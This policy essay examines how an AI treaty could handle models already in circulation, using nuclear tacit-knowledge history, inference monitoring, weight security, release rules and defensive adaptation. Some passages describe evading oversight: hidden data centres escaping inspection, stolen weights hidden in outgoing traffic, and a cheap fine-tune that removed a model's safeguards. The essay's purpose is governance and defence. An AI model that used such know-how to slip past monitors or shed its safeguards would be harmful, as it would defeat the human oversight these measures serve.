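*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) summarised some of their evidence for newspaper readers. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

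The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs with up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgement. The longer version of the article in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, adds more recent evidence from Iraq, which bought specialised furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and software but still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. One of its designs was so close to setting itself off that an inspector said he would not want to be nearby if it fell off a desk.

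MacKenzie and Spinardi concede several good reasons to doubt how far this goes. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium as well as design a bomb, so the four years do not measure the difficulty of design alone. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists many other things a state needs, including fissile material, processing plants, computing power, money and a test site. A shortage of any of them could delay a programme. The designers may have stressed their own judgement because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. Anyone starting again would know that the bomb works, and could borrow skills from nuclear power and conventional explosives.

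Another objection is that a crude bomb may not need much special skill. The former Los Alamos designer Theodore Taylor argued in the 1970s that someone with fissile material could build one with ordinary equipment. He later coauthored an analysis that gave more weight to the practical difficulties. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years. Nobody built it, so the experiment supports the critics on design but doesn't show how hard the bomb would be to make.

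When the United States began refurbishing some of its warheads in the 2000s, it no longer knew how to make a material code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers took several years to recover the process, and then discovered that it depended on an impurity whose importance the original makers had not known. The case supports both sides, because it shows that a weapons programme can lose a skill within a generation but that a rich country with surviving samples can regain it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of making disarmament last, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions behind the weapons, which seems better than relying on forgetting alone.

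People who train very large AI models have skills of this kind. They learn from experience how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to rescue a failing run. Scher and colleagues envisage a halt that could last for decades, long enough for many of those skills to fade. A trained model's weights would not fade in this way. They are explicit knowledge, because another person can copy them exactly and run the model without meeting anyone who trained it. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that machines can take over some skills that once existed only in people. An existing model that can write training code and diagnose failed runs would do that for AI development, and could help a new generation relearn the skills that had been lost.

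## What a treaty can do about existing models

Governments cannot collect every copy of a model that people have downloaded. They can still try to control large-scale use of the model, keep the next one from spreading the same way, and limit the harm anyone can do with existing copies. How well each measure works depends mostly on how widely the weights have spread.

| Measure | What it acts on | One holder | A few holders | Published weights |
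|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring inference in declared data centres | Large-scale use | Helps | Helps if all declare their sites | Reaches large services only |
| Securing weights and controlling releases | New copies | Helps | Helps if all comply | Too late |
| Controlling access to closed models | Outputs | Helps | Helps if all apply the same rules | No effect |
| Preparing defences | Harm | Helps | Helps | Helps |

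### Checking what data centres run

The MIRI draft would put inspectors, cameras and power sensors in declared data centres to catch forbidden training. Operators would report what their chips were doing, and the treaty body could rerun some of the work to check. If governments also wanted to control inference, inspectors would need to know which model was running and what people were using it for.

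Researchers have made some progress on identifying the model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record the time and a hash of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. Inspectors can later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic, and only a small sample of the work needs to be repeated. If 1% of the declared answers came from a different model, rerunning 300 answers chosen at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of exposing at least one of them.

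*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes another method, in which the hardware issues receipts for inference. A receipt could show that the model had passed certain tests, or that particular safeguards were switched on. The method needs a secure processor attached to each AI chip. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

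Neither method settles what people may use the model for. The fingerprinting proposal explicitly leaves out whether the declared work complies with the rules. Many AI companies already scan requests for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this scanning is. In cybersecurity, a request may not reveal whether the user is an attacker or a defender, because both can ask a model to find the flaws in the same program.

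Monitoring has the advantage of applying to both open and closed models. A cloud company that serves Kimi K3 to thousands of customers would face the same inspections as OpenAI. But customers would lose privacy, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Chips might also sit idle if the monitoring technology is immature, because the MIRI draft would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot adequately verify.

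The technology for verifying AI workloads is still immature. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) relies on measurements of the electric current in an NVIDIA H200, a much simpler case than a data centre with 100,000 chips and an uncooperative owner. Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

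Anyone with bad intentions could avoid monitoring by using an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for such sites with infrared images, inspections and the records of companies that supply data centres, but it concedes that a well-hidden or underwater site would be hard to find this way. Small groups would therefore escape detection. A hidden operator who wanted to run a million agents would still need thousands of chips, and monitoring makes it hard to use declared ones for this. Monitoring therefore protects much better against mass use than against a single group with two servers.

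### Why Scher and colleagues want to halt first

Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid most of this. Once someone has trained a model that is catastrophic just to run, or one that can automate much of AI research, it is too late to limit only training, and governments must also control inference.

They also think it is much easier for inspectors to tell whether someone is creating a new model than whether an old one is doing something dangerous. Their draft can focus on the easier task because, as of August 2025, existing models did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance superintelligence through inference alone.

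OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 weakens part of this premise. A model with that rating would do its damage through inference, so a ban on further training would not prevent that damage. In the Firefox attacks, a weaker, open-weight model did damage the same way on a smaller scale.

OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and a severe cyberattack still falls far short of the human extinction that Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent. The rating also doesn't measure how much AI research Astra can do. A treaty aimed only at superintelligence might therefore still need only light monitoring of inference, though its drafters would have to test current models rather than rely on a judgement from August 2025. A training limit alone is probably no longer enough to prevent serious cyberattacks.

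### Thirty months of talks

Slow negotiations make the problem worse. Suppose talks on an AI treaty last 30 months, as the SALT I talks did, and developers keep training and publishing models throughout. The table shows what happens if open-weight models stay a fixed number of months behind closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the skill, and the 12-month row uses the upper end of that range.

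| Lag | Open models match the best closed model from the start of talks | Time left until signature | Closed models that open ones match at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 4 | 26 months | Those of month 26 |
| 8 months | Month 8 | 22 months | Those of month 22 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | 18 months | Those of month 18 |

If models that fit on a gaming graphics card trail the best closed models by about a year, even home users could run a model as capable as the best closed model of month 18 by the time the treaty was signed.

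Talks that opened in September 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra, would end in March 2029. If open-weight models continued to lag in cyber skills by as much as they have recently, one would match Astra in early 2027, about two years before the talks ended.

START I took nine years of intermittent negotiation, so SALT I was not especially slow by the standards of arms control. Even a very quick treaty would leave little time. The MIRI draft bans training from the day it takes effect but gives governments 120 days to find and register their large chip clusters. Inspectors would therefore not have a full list of the machines to watch until about the end of the four-month lag, when an open-weight equivalent would already be due.

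Negotiators could agree not to train or publish stronger models during the talks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did something similar with nuclear tests, which they stopped in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. France was not part of the arrangement and tested its first bomb in 1960. An AI standstill would have the same weakness if a capable developer stayed outside it. Public talks about a ban might also encourage developers to publish their models before it took effect.

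### Securing closed weights

The surest way to avoid having to recall a model is to keep it with one holder. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre. All inference with the model would also be much easier to monitor, because every copy would be in a known place.

Limits on outgoing traffic protect a model better on a small cluster than in a large service. At four bytes per token, a 16-chip cluster that writes 30,000 tokens a second sends out 120 kilobytes a second. A thief who secretly used all of that capacity would need about five months to send out a file the size of Kimi K3's. A service that wrote 50,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million customers would send out 20 terabytes a day, and the thief could hide the same file in less than two hours of traffic. Large services therefore have to check the content of outgoing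 traffic as well as its volume.

Governments could test a developer's security by hiring professionals to attack its systems, as companies already do. But the developer may not want inspectors from a rival country to learn where its defences are weak. A treaty could instead have each government certify its own developers to an agreed standard, which would be less intrusive but also less convincing to other governments.

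Strong security would be expensive, and no developer has publicly shown that it can resist a determined state. Strong security is still worth having because every other control on a closed model depends on knowing who has the weights, and someone with a stolen copy has no reason to admit it.

### Rules for publishing new models

A developer can also spread a model by publishing it. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) treats AI companies' release decisions as a matter for arms control because those decisions can change global security faster than governments can write rules.

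A treaty could prohibit or delay the publication of models above a certain level of ability. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer a tiered system in which developers share more of a model as the evidence for its safety improves. They point out that one company can currently publish, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for a release rule. People in China allegedly used Meta's Llama models for military purposes, although the licence prohibited this.

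The right level may also change as defences improve. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing the danger a release creates with the harm society can absorb, so a model could be too dangerous to publish this year and acceptable later. For example, if browser makers delivered security fixes to users as soon as they published them, a model that can turn fixes into attacks would be less dangerous to release. Tests before release would have to include versions deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful, since anyone with the weights can do the same.

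Governments could check a release rule fairly easily, because published models are visible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every publicly available model to a training run that inspectors have verified. If a model had no match, governments would know that someone had trained it in secret or misreported the run. They could then look for the violator, though the check would not bring the weights back.

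The rule would be hard to maintain for long because more and more organisations can train a model of any given level. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, which only OpenAI could offer in 2020. A single developer outside the treaty could publish a dangerous model for everyone. This is a good objection to a permanent ban, but a weaker one to a rule that aims only for delay, since very few developers can match a new frontier model in its first months, and those months are useful to defenders.

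### The case against restricting open weights

Many researchers and governments want open-weight models to continue. They have good reasons, and some of them concern safety.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions can push people towards models that governments can monitor less easily. Users who cannot get an open model legally may turn to unofficial copies or to foreign providers not covered by the rules. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips.

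These examples show that people evade restrictions on AI, but not that restrictions make the world less safe overall. Office workers who use a forbidden chatbot pose a different problem from a criminal group looking for the best available hacking model. A release rule also differs from the restrictions in his examples because it would keep a powerful model from becoming public, so people would have no unofficial copy to turn to unless someone leaked or stole it. His argument is much stronger against banning models that are already on thousands of computers, since a ban would leave the files in place and lead people to use them in secret.

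The effect on poorer countries is a more serious concern. Gomes cites research finding that the major public cloud services have data centres in only 39 countries, and offer AI chips in only 30 of those. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most other countries cannot train frontier models, but they can download one, adapt it to local languages and laws, and run it on their own machines. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to an American or Chinese company and accept its terms.

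A treaty could offer subsidised access to closed models to countries that join. Gomes thinks such alternatives would keep more activity where governments can monitor it. But a country would not have its own copy of the model, and the foreign supplier could cut off its access during a dispute. Countries that fear this would have a reason to reject the treaty, or to train their own models if they could.

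Open weights also help researchers and defenders. Outsiders can examine a published model directly instead of relying on the developer's account. A hospital or power company can search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that open weights bring significant research and commercial benefits, especially for people with fewer resources, but stresses that users can remove the safeguards more easily and use the models without being monitored.

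Gomes adds that closed models have the same weakness if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could respond by closing the account or changing the service, but the developer of a published model can't. The experiment is therefore a reason to control fine-tuning services, but it doesn't justify treating closed and published models as equally risky.

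Gomes would rather leave weights open and put the controls in the chips that run them. This could work for new AI chips in large data centres, but it would do little about the many older chips and gaming cards without such controls. He partly acknowledges this when he discusses the transition from old hardware. On balance, his case counts heavily against broad restrictions on ordinary open models. It is weaker against delaying the release of the few models that could give many people a severe new means of attack, because defenders can get early access without everyone else getting it too.

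### Who may use a closed model

As long as the developer keeps the weights, it can decide who receives the outputs. Banks must already verify their customers' identities and sources of money, and Ansari describes similar rules for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. These providers would check each customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. A treaty could extend the rules to companies that sell access to the strongest models. Scher and colleagues mention the harsher option of stopping countries outside the treaty from using members' models at all.

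Inspectors could audit the customer records and compare them with a sample of requests. If the hardware issued receipts for inference, they could also check that the required safeguards were running. A treaty might require developers to train models to refuse requests that violate it. Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

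These rules would also affect legitimate users. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of virology, where blocking a model's knowledge could hinder a terrorist but also students and scientists who study diseases. Identity checks solve part of this problem, because a provider can give a known laboratory access that it denies to strangers. But small companies, independent researchers and people in countries with poor records would find it harder to qualify.

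Chinese companies' use of Claude shows how easily customers can evade such rules. But the exchanges Anthropic counted averaged only about 670 per fraudulent account, which suggests that a stricter system could help. If unverified accounts had been limited to 100 exchanges each, the companies would have needed 160,000 accounts to collect the same data. They might have managed that, or found people to pass the identity checks for them, but it would have been slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

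If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested, the developer can cut off the wrong customers the same day, though access rules cannot take back answers that people have already collected.

### Preparing for capability that has already spread

Once a model is published, governments can only reduce the harm that people can do with it. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, meaning steps that lower the damage from a given AI capability without changing who has it. They compare it to climate policy, where countries build flood defences as well as cutting emissions.

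They describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Limits on training and release act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the rest. The table applies this to their example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving him access to secret files.

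| Type of adaptation | What it tries to prevent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | The harmful use | Make it harder to find the names and contact details of staff |
| Defence | The first harm | Train staff to recognise the emails, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Remedy | The wider damage | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the files cannot rely on them |

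A treaty could require its members to repair critical software within a fixed time, share information about attacks, or keep stocks of protective equipment. These steps work equally well whether a criminal uses a closed model, a stolen one or one from Hugging Face. Other governments could check compliance with some of these requirements through ordinary audits and joint exercises, without looking at a model.

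In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which is always expensive to reach, from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. The first developer to reach that level may need a world-class data centre, but the cost then falls quickly, so a ban has to cover more people every year. She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until governments had to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land.

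Real nuclear weapons have not become easier to make in that way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that even nuclear controls were enormously costly, and were somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. AI chips are a bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less so for running an old one.

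Toner calls the time between a frontier capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments can use it to strengthen defences, knowing roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests that developers can lengthen it by delaying open releases, and researchers by getting better at predicting dangerous capabilities. If tests gave a clear warning six months before a closed model reached a given level of capability, and open models reached it four months after the closed model, defenders would have ten months. Delaying the open release by six months would give them sixteen.

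The usual lag of open-weight models gives defenders enough time to fix many programs and warn the companies that run critical systems, but little time to replace the old equipment in a country's power stations. Vaccines can also take longer than this lag. The first Covid-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was exceptionally fast. Defenders would therefore need to start the slow projects before they could point to a particular model as the reason.

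Money is another constraint. *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that people have to build and fund the necessary institutions before such efforts can grow. Researchers are at least paying more attention to societal resilience, which the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* made a main area of AI safety research, alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release.

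Scher and colleagues reply that defence will not be enough. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker because an attack is cheap and protection is very hard. Even where defence can eventually win, attackers may have the new tools before defenders have fixed every weakness. They think superintelligence would very likely produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against in time.

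Toner accepts much of this. She doubts that adaptation would suffice if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she leaves AI takeover out of her argument. She writes mainly about people misusing models, while Scher and colleagues write mainly about superintelligence, so both could be right. A later stage of Scher and colleagues' draft plan includes joint measures to protect critical infrastructure. Preparing defences against models that are already public is necessary whatever one thinks of a halt, because a halt would not recall them.

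### What governments have said

In 2026 the United States and China argued publicly more about the distillation of closed models than about the weights already in circulation. Neither government announced a major breakthrough on AI when their presidents met in November, and a joint rule on existing models would certainly have been one.

Earlier policies suggest that governments would start treaty talks far apart. According to Özcan and colleagues, countries had no shared standard in July 2025 for when developers should publish the weights of advanced models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice advised developers to adopt safety measures before releasing any general-purpose model, open or closed, and noted that open models are hard to monitor after release. Chinese rules also covered both kinds, but focused on matters such as content control and intellectual property. The United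 States had no binding rules for open weights, and its AI Action Plan, published that month, encouraged developers to release them.

Informal talks have gone further on misuse. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* presents essays in which American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue explore whether their countries could cooperate against the misuse of AI by groups such as terrorists. The participants do not speak for their governments, but such misuse is a sensible place to begin, because neither government gains much from a published model that helps terrorists attack both countries. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest that, before any agreement to stop training, Washington work with Beijing on standards for open weights and for testing models' ability to help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction.
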